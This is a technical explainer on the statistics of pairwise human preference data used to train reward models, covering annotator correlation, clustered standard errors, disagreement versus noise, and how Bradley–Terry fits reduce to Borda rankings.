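Even a correlation of 0.05 can overturn a conclusion, and it takes little disagreement to produce one. It arises if annotators' personal win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 11 points. Suppose a developer observes a win rate of 51.5% for longer responses. A developer who ignores the correlation would calculate that this is three standard errors from an even split and conclude that people prefer longer responses. With the correct standard error, chance alone would produce a deviation this large about one time in five.

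More labels from the same people hardly help. As $n$ grows, the effective number of labels approaches the number of annotators divided by $\rho$, which is 2,000 here. If the same 100 annotators gave 1,000 labels each, the 100,000 labels would count as about 1,960. Ten thousand labels from 10,000 different people would count as 10,000.

Correlation among an annotator's judgments also increases the number of labels needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that it takes about 731 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56%. Eight annotators could supply them at 100 labels each. With a within-annotator correlation of 0.05, the developer would need about 4,350 labels from 44 annotators.

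Effects of this size occur in real data. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students judged 60 pairs of short stories, choosing the better story on five qualities and overall. The pairs covered three match-ups between language models, which gave 18 win rates. Ten differed significantly from 50% when the analysis allowed only for variation between story pairs, but only five did when it also allowed for variation between annotators. One student chose the reasoning model's story 37% of the time overall, and another chose it 80% of the time. Across the 18 win rates, the median variance between annotators corresponds to a within-annotator correlation of roughly 0.08, so 0.05 is not a pessimistic figure for a subjective task.

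The emoji study's results are more extreme. Sadab and Sakhawat found that 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant when they treated sentences as the unit of analysis, but none were when they treated annotators as the unit. They calculated that no number of sentences could make a ranking from three annotators reliable by the usual standard, whereas 27 annotators could make it reliable with the existing 290 sentences.

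### Standard errors clustered by annotator

The usual correction is to treat each annotator's labels as one block. Let $g_k$ be annotator $k$'s contribution to the gradient at the fitted utilities, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. With one item's utility fixed at zero, the clustered estimate of the variance is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat u) = H^{-1} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k g_k^{\top} \Big) H^{-1}$$

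Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator. The ordinary formula uses $H^{-1}$ alone. If annotators' labels are independent and the model is correct, the middle term is close to $H$ and the two formulas give nearly the same variance. If each annotator's labels consistently pull the estimate in one direction, the entries of $g_k$ are large and the clustered variance grows.

In the earlier example, three annotators chose X nine, eight and one times out of ten. At the fitted gap of 0.41, their contributions to the gradient were +3, +2 and −5. The squares of these contributions add up to 38, and $H$ is $30 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 7.2$. The clustered standard error is therefore $\sqrt{38}/7.2$, or 0.86, compared with 0.37 from the ordinary formula. If all three had chosen X six times in ten, every contribution would be zero and so would the clustered standard error, even though thirty comparisons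 can't determine the gap exactly. The method needs dozens of annotators to give trustworthy results.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale between counting each block as a single observation, when its labels are perfectly correlated, and using the ordinary formula, when they are uncorrelated. Miller applied the correction to grouped test questions, and on one reading test with several questions per passage it tripled the standard error. The size of the correction depends on the choice of block. Lee clustered votes from Chatbot Arena by prompt and found almost no inflation, with a median ratio of 1.000, but that result doesn't show how much clustering by annotator would change the standard error.

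Clustering by annotator also treats different annotators as independent, and they may not be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If the correlation within a group were 0.1, 1,000 annotators giving one label each would count as about 48 independent labels. They chose 0.1 for illustration and point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among annotators who train language models.

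*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines a panel of nine language-model judges from seven families. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the panel provides only about two independent votes by Kish's formula. Replacing annotators with several AI judges therefore doesn't remove the problem of dependent votes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish correlation from a shift that annotators share. Suppose stressful working conditions affect a fifth of the labels and raise the chance of choosing the more comforting response by 15 points in those labels. The pooled win rate then moves by 3 points. Larger samples reduce random error but do not remove this shift.

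### When different people label different pairs

The problems so far mostly reduce precision. But if groups of annotators have different tastes and label different pairs, the fitted order can also be wrong.

Suppose Group 1 ranks three items C, A, B from best to worst, and Group 2 ranks them B, C, A. Annotators in each group choose an item over the one ranked just below it 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39. Group 1 labels only A against B, and Group 2 labels only B against C. A wins 80% of the first comparisons and B wins 80% of the second, so the joint fit places A above B and B above C.

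| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from best to worst | C, A, B | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Chance of choosing A over B | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| Chance of choosing B over C | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of choosing A over C | 20% | 20% | 94% |

Both groups prefer C to A, but the joint fit predicts that annotators will choose A 94% of the time. The fit reproduces both observed win rates exactly, so checking it against the collected labels would not reveal the problem. Clustered standard errors would not reveal it either, because the annotators within each group agree.

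If both groups labelled all three pairs equally often, the joint fit would put C first and A last. It would predict that annotators choose C over A 74% of the time, reasonably close to the true 80%. The groups' tastes are the same in both versions, which differ only in how often each group labels each pair.

The consistency proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that the expected mix of pairs is the same for every annotator, which rules out the first version. Developers can meet this condition by giving everyone all the pairs or by drawing each person's pairs at random. When annotators do share one utility, uneven assignment affects only the precision of the estimates, as long as the comparisons link all the items.

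Developers have the most control over this assumption, but they often have a good reason to break it. Software engineers, for example, are better than poets at judging code. But if engineers like terse answers and nobody else labels code, developers can't tell from the data whether terseness suits code or engineers just prefer it. Sending some of each kind of prompt to other annotators would help separate the two explanations, though the labels would be less expert.

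### What the fit converges to when the model is wrong

If annotators differ in these ways, the Bradley–Terry model with one utility is usually misspecified, meaning that no choice of utilities reproduces the process behind the labels. The maximum likelihood estimate still settles down as the data grow. Let $f_{ab}$ be the share of all comparisons that involve $a$ and $b$, and let $p_{ab}$ be the long-run pooled win rate of $a$ over $b$. The average log-likelihood per comparison approaches

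$$\text{constant} - \sum_{a<b} f_{ab}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ab} \,\|\, \sigma(u_a - u_b)\big)$$

where

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probability $q$ equals the true $p$ and grows as they move apart. The constant doesn't depend on the utilities, so the utilities that maximise the likelihood are those with the smallest total divergence. Lecture notes from Stanford give a short derivation of the general result and refer to a 1982 paper by Halbert White for the exact conditions. In a review of White's later book, the statistician Shalizi describes the limit as the best approximation to the truth.

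In the earlier three-item example, A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% and A beat C 60%. The fitted utilities were 0.76, 0 and −0.76, which leave an average divergence of 0.134 per comparison. Matching the first two win rates exactly would make the model predict that A beats C 99% of the time, and the average divergence would rise to 0.366. The best approximation therefore has moderate errors on all three pairs rather than one very large error.

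Because of the weights $f_{ab}$, the fitted utility depends on how often the developer collects each pair. If annotators compare A with C ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted gap between A and C falls from about 1.5 to about 0.5, even though the three win rates and everyone's preferences stay the same. When every pair is equally frequent, the limit ranks items by their Borda scores.

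Other definitions of "closest" give other answers. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts each pair's win rates to log-odds and fits utilities whose gaps match them best by least squares, weighting all pairs equally. In the example, the gap between A and C is about 1.7, however often annotators compare each pair. The method doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, but it still reduces three inconsistent win rates to one scale.

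A Bayesian analysis has the same limit. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates around the models allowed by the prior that are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In ordinary cases with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior also keeps narrowing at the usual rate, but its width does not reflect the misspecification. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that the true coverage of the posterior's intervals can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level.

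For the 100 annotators with a correlation of 0.05, a nominal 95% interval for the utility gap would contain the population value only about 58% of the time after 100 labels each. After 10,000 labels each, the interval would be ten times narrower and would contain that value about 7% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that intervals from models with several levels can be too wide or too narrow, depending on the true process.

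A sandwich estimator can correct the width of an interval but does not change its centre. In the example with two groups, more labels of the same kind would increase the joint fit's statistical confidence that A ranks above C, even though both groups prefer C.

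## How much do annotators disagree, and can the data separate disagreement from noise?

How misleading a single utility is depends on how much annotators differ and whether their differences persist. Few datasets can be used to measure either. Li and colleagues generated their votes with a language model partly because most existing datasets have too few annotators per item to estimate vote shares.

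### Disagreement between annotators

MultiPref, released in 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators assumed "no variability in intra-group annotators", which would make the experts interchangeable. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this assumption and found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the comparisons, including cases where one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

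Comparing experts with crowdworkers is harder because two annotators who disagree have no majority. Depending on how Jha broke these splits, the two groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the comparisons. The cleanest figures come from the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Results were similar in MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, where its authors and the experts they recruited gave different answers on 30.5% of 246 cases and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

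These reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose each of the four annotators independently chooses the more popular response 82% of the time and never calls a tie. When the annotators within each pair agree, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time.

Jha also checked whether annotators agree more when one model is much better than the other, as they should if they share one utility and differ only by chance. The expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and on 51% of those between the most unequal ones. This is only weak evidence against pure noise, because the better model can easily give the worse response to a particular prompt.

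### Why leaderboards hide the disagreement

The six models rank in the same order by win rate with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'. Each win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so reversals in favour of a model largely cancel reversals against it. Switching from one group to the other moved a model's win rate by only about 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation).

Such a shift is more likely to change the order when models are close together. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of changing places but did not. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the trials. If ten models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, the probability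 of at least one changing position would be 86%. With twenty models, it would be 99.97%.

Jha conjectures that reward models are more exposed than leaderboards to disagreement between crowd and expert annotators, because they learn from individual labels. The paper tests this only for language models used as judges, which agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the expert majority. A reward model also averages over many comparisons through its shared weights, so some reversals may cancel as they do in a leaderboard, but a consistent difference between the groups, such as a preference for longer answers, would not.

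### Similar responses hide different values

Measured disagreement also depends on which responses annotators compare. If two responses express the same values, people with opposing values may well pick the same one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* demonstrates this with a nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose among four responses, three of which were selected to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as traditional against secular. In every country, many people fell towards each end of both main scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. The models' range of values matched only 41% of the participants.

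Some of the spread among participants must be chance, because each person's position on a scale averages only about seven choices, if the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales. Someone who picked at random among the three selected responses would have a score that varied by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But chance can't explain why sets of four responses sampled from a model contained a traditional option only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

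The researchers used that method to build Community Alignment, so its annotators had more to disagree about. It also has unusual overlap between annotators:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators per item | Records who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 169,352 | 1 | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | Yes |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |

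PRISM recruited 1,500 people to rate chatbot responses, many on questions about values. Each conversation belongs to one participant, as Jha points out, so we can't calculate how often two people disagree about the same item. We can still measure how consistent each participant was.

### Why annotators give different answers

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators. A text may be ambiguous or lack context. Instructions may be unclear, or a finer rating scale may magnify small differences. Annotators differ in their stable values and habits, and sometimes they are careless or tired.

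Group labels are an unreliable substitute for knowing who answered. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, and that demographic traits explain little of the disagreement in tasks such as judging word similarity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites an earlier analysis, *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which found that disagreement in preference data often comes from underspecified prompts, refusals and differences in response style, rather than from simple mistakes.

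These causes call for different remedies. More labels will average out carelessness. They will not settle whether a chatbot should have refused.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, who judged the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval is about 57% to 79%, even ignoring clustering by person. "Slightly better" answers were less stable than "much better" ones, and the researchers tested their models only on the latter.

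An annotator who picks the same favourite 80% of the time, independently each time, would repeat a choice 68% of the time. That 80% is close to the 82% that could produce all of MultiPref's reversals by chance. This is only a rough check because the tasks and people were different, but it shows why the reversals alone can't separate disagreement from noise. Xu and Jurgens report a comparable figure from a 2025 study of four language tasks, in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

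*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched PRISM for accidental repeats and found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases, or 20%. The median of the annotators' individual rates was 56%, so the annotators who supplied most of the cases must have been more consistent than usual. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by any lasting preference.

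The same paper analysed PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These annotators therefore differed systematically from the rest, and a developer who filters them out as noise would also shift the result towards stricter judgments. Part of the pattern may be an artefact, however, since an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

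### One vote per person fits many populations

Suppose 60% of the votes on a pair go to A and each vote comes from a different person. At least four populations could produce this:

| Population | Votes for A | Chance that two people differ | Chance that one person differs on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 0.48 | 0 |
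| Half pick A 90% of the time, half pick A 30% of the time | 60% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Everyone has no preference 80% of the time and tosses a coin, and otherwise picks A | 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The chance that two people disagree is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$ in every row, because it depends only on the overall share. One label per person therefore can't separate the two readings of a Bradley–Terry probability described earlier, or tell the other two rows apart.

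A developer should respond differently to each of these populations. If everyone picks A with probability 0.6, A is slightly better for everyone. If 60% of people always pick A, serving A to everyone gives the other 40% the response they like less. If most people have no preference, the choice hardly matters, and other responses may be worth trying.

Economists have studied the same problem. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) asks whether inconsistent choices come from errors or from different preferences. Liang shows that if there are only a few distinct preferences, an analyst can sometimes recover how many there are by keeping both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices as small as possible. Without such an assumption, the analyst needs different data.

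### What repeats and abstentions reveal

Saravanan and colleagues work out which data would help separate disagreement from noise. Let a choice of A count as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$. Let $m_k$ be the average answer annotator $k$ would give if asked the same comparison many times, and let $\mu$ and $\tau$ be the mean and variance of $m_k$ across annotators. Then $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement, and it is zero if all annotators have the same average answer, however noisy their individual answers are.

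Two answers differ exactly when their product is $-1$, so the chance of a difference is one half of one minus the average product. For two different people, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two independent answers from one person it is the average of $m_k^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$. Therefore

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

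The rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator gives different answers to the same comparison, is half the variance $\tau$ of annotators' mean answers. In the table, $\mu$ is 0.2 throughout. If 60% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B, then $\tau$ is 0.96 and the difference is 0.48. If half of them pick A 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, their mean answers are 0.8 and −0.4, so $\tau$ is 0.36 and the difference is 0.18.

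The identity also holds for averages over many pairs, so it is practical to use. A thousand repeated comparisons, spread over many annotators and pairs, would estimate the average same-annotator disagreement rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The different-annotator rate has to come from the same pairs and the same kind of annotators. Subtracting the 32% in the three-day repeat test from the 50.1% in MultiPref would mix two tasks, two groups of people and two ways of counting ties.

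Repeats can't distinguish random choice from having no preference. Both rows of the table with a repeat rate of 0.48 have $\tau = 0$. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to let annotators abstain. Nobody would abstain if everyone picks A with probability 0.6, whereas people who have no preference 80% of the time would abstain that often.

| Data | Average preference ($\mu$) | Lasting disagreement ($\tau$) | Share with no preference |
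|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous forced choice per person | Yes | No | No |
| Forced choices plus repeats by the same person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices with an option to abstain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forced choices, repeats and abstentions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that these limits apply to any method of analysis. If two populations give the same win rates, every test based on anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Even the "yes" for forced choices assumes that people with no preference pick each response equally often. If they tend to pick the longer response or the one on the left, the win rate mixes this habit with real preferences.

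The identity assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent given their lasting tendencies. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are, which exaggerates $\tau$. Hiding the earlier choices and waiting three days reduce this problem but may not remove it.

A positive $\tau$ also doesn't prove that annotators have different values, because consistent differences in how they read the question make $\tau$ positive too. Repeats can't distinguish the two causes, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question.

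### Why anonymous comparisons don't reveal types of annotator

Suppose a developer knows that annotators differ and wants to find out what types of annotators there are and how common each type is. Statisticians call such a population a mixture. Comparisons often don't provide enough information to work this out, even when they cover many different pairs.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that we can't always tell from comparisons whether annotators disagree or what they disagree about. In the proof, each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as length and formality. Half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, each response in a pair is preferred 50%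 of the time overall, whatever the weights are. Annotators who are divided about length therefore produce the same data as annotators who are divided about formality, or who don't care about either.

The problem doesn't require an even split. Suppose 60% of annotators like long responses and 40% dislike them equally strongly. If $z$ is the utility gap between a longer and a shorter response for those who like length, the longer response wins with probability

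$$0.6\,\sigma(z) + 0.4\,\sigma(-z) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(z) = 0.2\,\sigma(z) + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% like long responses and 80% don't care about length. Both populations give the same choice probabilities for every pair, whatever the difference in length. But offering a shorter version would please 40% of the left-hand population and nobody in this one.

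*Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* studies an easier problem, in which each person answers one question without noise. One answer per person is enough to recover the distribution of preferences if people differ along a single dimension, such as how sweet they like their wine, but generally not if they differ along two or more.

Strong assumptions can sometimes make it possible to separate disagreement from noise. Suppose there are exactly two types of annotator, each with its own Bradley–Terry utilities for a fixed list of items. Four items give seven unknowns (three utility gaps per type and the size of one group) but only six win rates, while five items give nine unknowns and ten win rates. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such mixtures are generically identifiable, meaning that the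 win rates determine the two types except in a vanishingly small set of cases. According to Fang and colleagues, this holds if there are at least five items and the data cover every pair.

The mirror-image populations above are among the exceptions. Populations close to them also produce almost identical win rates, so telling them apart would take very large samples. Different types of annotator could plausibly want roughly opposite things.

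### What choices among three add

One way to separate disagreement from noise is to show each annotator three responses instead of two. Suppose the responses are long, medium and short, and half the annotators have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for them while the other half have −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all annotators were indifferent. But when annotators choose the best of the three, only 12% pick the medium response, compared with 33% if they were indifferent. Few pick it because the annotators who reject the short response mostly prefer the long one, and vice versa.

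The general theorem comes from economics, where Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in 2012. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One choice per person among three or more options then determines the whole distribution of weights, provided that the options' features vary enough, people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see, and very extreme weights are rare. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to language models, but the weighted sum is a strong assumption for free text.

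*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a version of Thurstone's model in which an annotator who likes one item may be more likely to like another. With three or more items, infinitely many correlation patterns fit the same pairwise win rates, but annotators' choices of the best of three items determine the pattern. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so this method suits a fixed list better than a stream of new responses.

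Being able to identify the types in principle doesn't make it easy. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. They trained a separate model for each inferred type and measured how often the best of them predicted each personality's choices:

| Training data | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
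| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Personality known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the shortfall remained.

Even with full rankings, some populations can't be told apart. Fang and colleagues cite results on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. With ten items, populations with as few as six types can be indistinguishable, although nearly all populations with up to 24 types can be recovered. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues drop the assumption about how utilities produce choices and allow any distribution of rankings. Even with choices from many different sets of options, they can only bound how common each ranking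 is.

### What several answers from one person add

The other remedy is to record who gave each answer and ask each person more than one question, which needn't be identical. If 60% of people always prefer the longer response and 40% the shorter, each person will answer consistently, whereas if 80% of people don't care, those people would switch back and forth. This difference can't be seen when the votes are anonymous.

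Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons determine one person's weights. This takes at least as many comparisons as features, and in practice many more, because each answer is only noisy evidence of a probability. Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per annotator could therefore be enough to estimate leanings on a few broad features, but not on the thousands of features inside a neural network. Methods that fit separate utilities make up for the shortage by assuming that annotators resemble one another.

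Repeated answers also help when the developer only wants an average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons reveal only the average win rate across people, not their average utility. The win rate gives extreme preferences less weight, so the two averages can favour different responses.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many answers per person would fix this, assuming that all users have the same known noise level and that repeated answers are independent. If someone chooses A in $W$ of $d$ comparisons, one of their methods estimates the gap (in the units used here) as

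$$\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{W}\Big) - \Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-W}\Big)$$

where an empty sum counts as zero. Unlike the maximum likelihood estimate, this stays finite when one person chooses A every time. For someone who chooses A 90% of the time, the true gap is 2.20. The estimate averages 0.80 with one answer, 1.72 with five and 2.01 with ten. The remaining error shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, and averaging over many people removes the random part.

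The number of answers needed per person therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Estimating each person's gap by maximum likelihood within the allowed range, and then averaging, needs a number of answers per person proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Detecting a difference one tenth as large would take a hundred times as many answers from each person with this method, but only a fixed number more with methods that achieve the logarithmic rate. Existing data have too few answers per person for either approach. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset, for example, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

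## What does the shared utility represent when annotators disagree?

Most developers have too few answers per person to tell types of annotator apart, so they fit one utility to everyone's comparisons. If annotators compare every pair equally often, that utility ranks the items by Borda score, which is each item's average pooled win rate against the others. This holds however much the annotators disagree, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

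### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Fitting stops when each item's predicted wins equal its observed wins. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, we can divide both totals by the number of comparisons per pair. For every item $a$ this gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(u_a - u_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the pooled win rate of $a$ over $b$. With $m$ items, the right-hand side is $(m-1)B_a$, where $B_a$ is the Borda score of $a$.

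Each item has a slightly different list of opponents, because no item plays itself. To give every item the same list, add an imaginary comparison of $a$ with itself, which contributes $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides:

$$g(u_a) = (m-1)B_a + \tfrac12, \qquad \text{where } g(t) = \sum_{b} \sigma(t - u_b)$$

The function $g$ is now the same for every item, and it rises with $t$ because each of its terms does. So the item with the higher Borda score must have the higher utility.

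*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for hidden context, its term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity. The proof also covers a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of $u_a$ to the left-hand side. That term also rises with $u_a$, so the order stays the same.

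The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's average points by the number of rivals gives its average win rate. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the equality between predicted and observed wins goes back to Zermelo, and several later authors rediscovered it. They all assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model, but the connection to voting matters most when the win rates don't come from such a model.

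The exact result depends on the logistic curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives an argument by Bühlmann and Huber from 1963. Suppose $k$ beat $l$, $l$ beat $m$, and $m$ beat $k$. Reversing all three results leaves every item with the same number of wins, so if a model's likelihood depends only on win totals, the reversal must not change it. Only the Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition. In Thurstone's model, the likelihood also depends on which opponents an item beat, so the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

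The theorem also assumes that each item's utility can be set independently of the others. A reward model computes all its utilities with the same weights, so it may not reach the Borda order, even though the comparisons push it in that direction.

### How a majority's favourite can come second

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers consistently, and every pair comes up equally often.

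| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Win rate against B | 60% | – | 0% |
| Win rate against C | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted utility, with C at zero | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The fitted utility ranks B first, about 0.31 above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. This is because B loses to A only narrowly and beats C every time, while A loses to C 40% of the time. The model predicts that annotators will choose A over B in 42% of comparisons, so it's wrong about which response most of them prefer. This underestimate is offset by an overestimate of how often A beats C, which the model puts at 78% when the true rate is 60%.

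In the ideal solution, the language model's probability for each response is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so the responses with the highest Borda scores gain the most. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves the same for direct preference optimisation. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.31 makes B about 21 times as likely as A if they started out equally likely.

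A developer who replaces the individual votes on each pair with a majority label also changes the voting rule, probably without meaning to. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out, the fitted order then ranks items by how many opponents each one beats by a majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A would come first under this rule because it beats both opponents.

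### The order depends on what else annotators compare

If we remove C from the example, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and leads B by 0.41, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

C needn't disappear completely for this to happen. Suppose the developer draws both items in each pair at random, and item $b$ makes up a share $q_b$ of the draws. The theorem still holds if we weight each opponent by its share:

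$$B_a = \sum_b q_b\, p_{ab}, \qquad \text{with } p_{aa} = \tfrac12$$

If C makes up a share $c$ of the draws and A and B split the rest equally, A's score minus B's is $0.1 - 0.5c$. A leads when $c$ is below $0.2$, and B leads when it is above. At $c = 0.2$, the two tie, and annotators compare A with B twice as often as they compare each with C.

A much smaller change in the draws can also reverse the ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for responses X, Y and Z, and the other has 3, 9 and 4. Y beats X in 50.2% of their comparisons, but X beats Z 57.5% of the time and Y beats Z 52.0% of the time. The fitted utility ranks Y above X when Z makes up 2% of the draws, and X above Y when Z makes up 4%. These are the rankings in the limit of unlimited data, so even with more labels,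 the ranking would still depend on how often Z is drawn.

The same paper looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers estimated utilities for groups of respondents and calculated Borda scores for the possible answers. Changing how often each answer would appear in comparisons could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough. These results show that the examples above aren't isolated cases, but the 20% figure doesn't carry over to reward models, because survey answers aren't chatbot responses and nobody had actually compared them in pairs.

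#### Copies and paraphrases

Language models make the problem worse because they often produce the same answer in several wordings. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, adding three copies of B that annotators can't tell from the original reduces C's share of the candidates to a sixth. As a result, A overtakes B, even though the copies give the developer no new information about what people want.

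*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Copies therefore split a single weight. If A, the copies of B, and C each cover a third of the space, B comes first again. They prove that, with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes the other responses' utilities. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and the weights depend on that choice.

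The remedy also assumes that win rates change gradually as responses become more different. Suppose A beats B when they are the only candidates. Then C is added, a clumsier paraphrase of B, and every annotator prefers B to C. Adding C puts B first. Giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each still leaves B ahead, with a score of 0.575 to A's 0.55.

#### Comparisons against one common opponent

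If the developer draws pairs in some other way, items can face different mixes of opponents, and the Borda result may fail altogether. Gölz and colleagues use the fit's bias towards frequently compared pairs to construct cases in which it ranks an item above one that annotators value much more.

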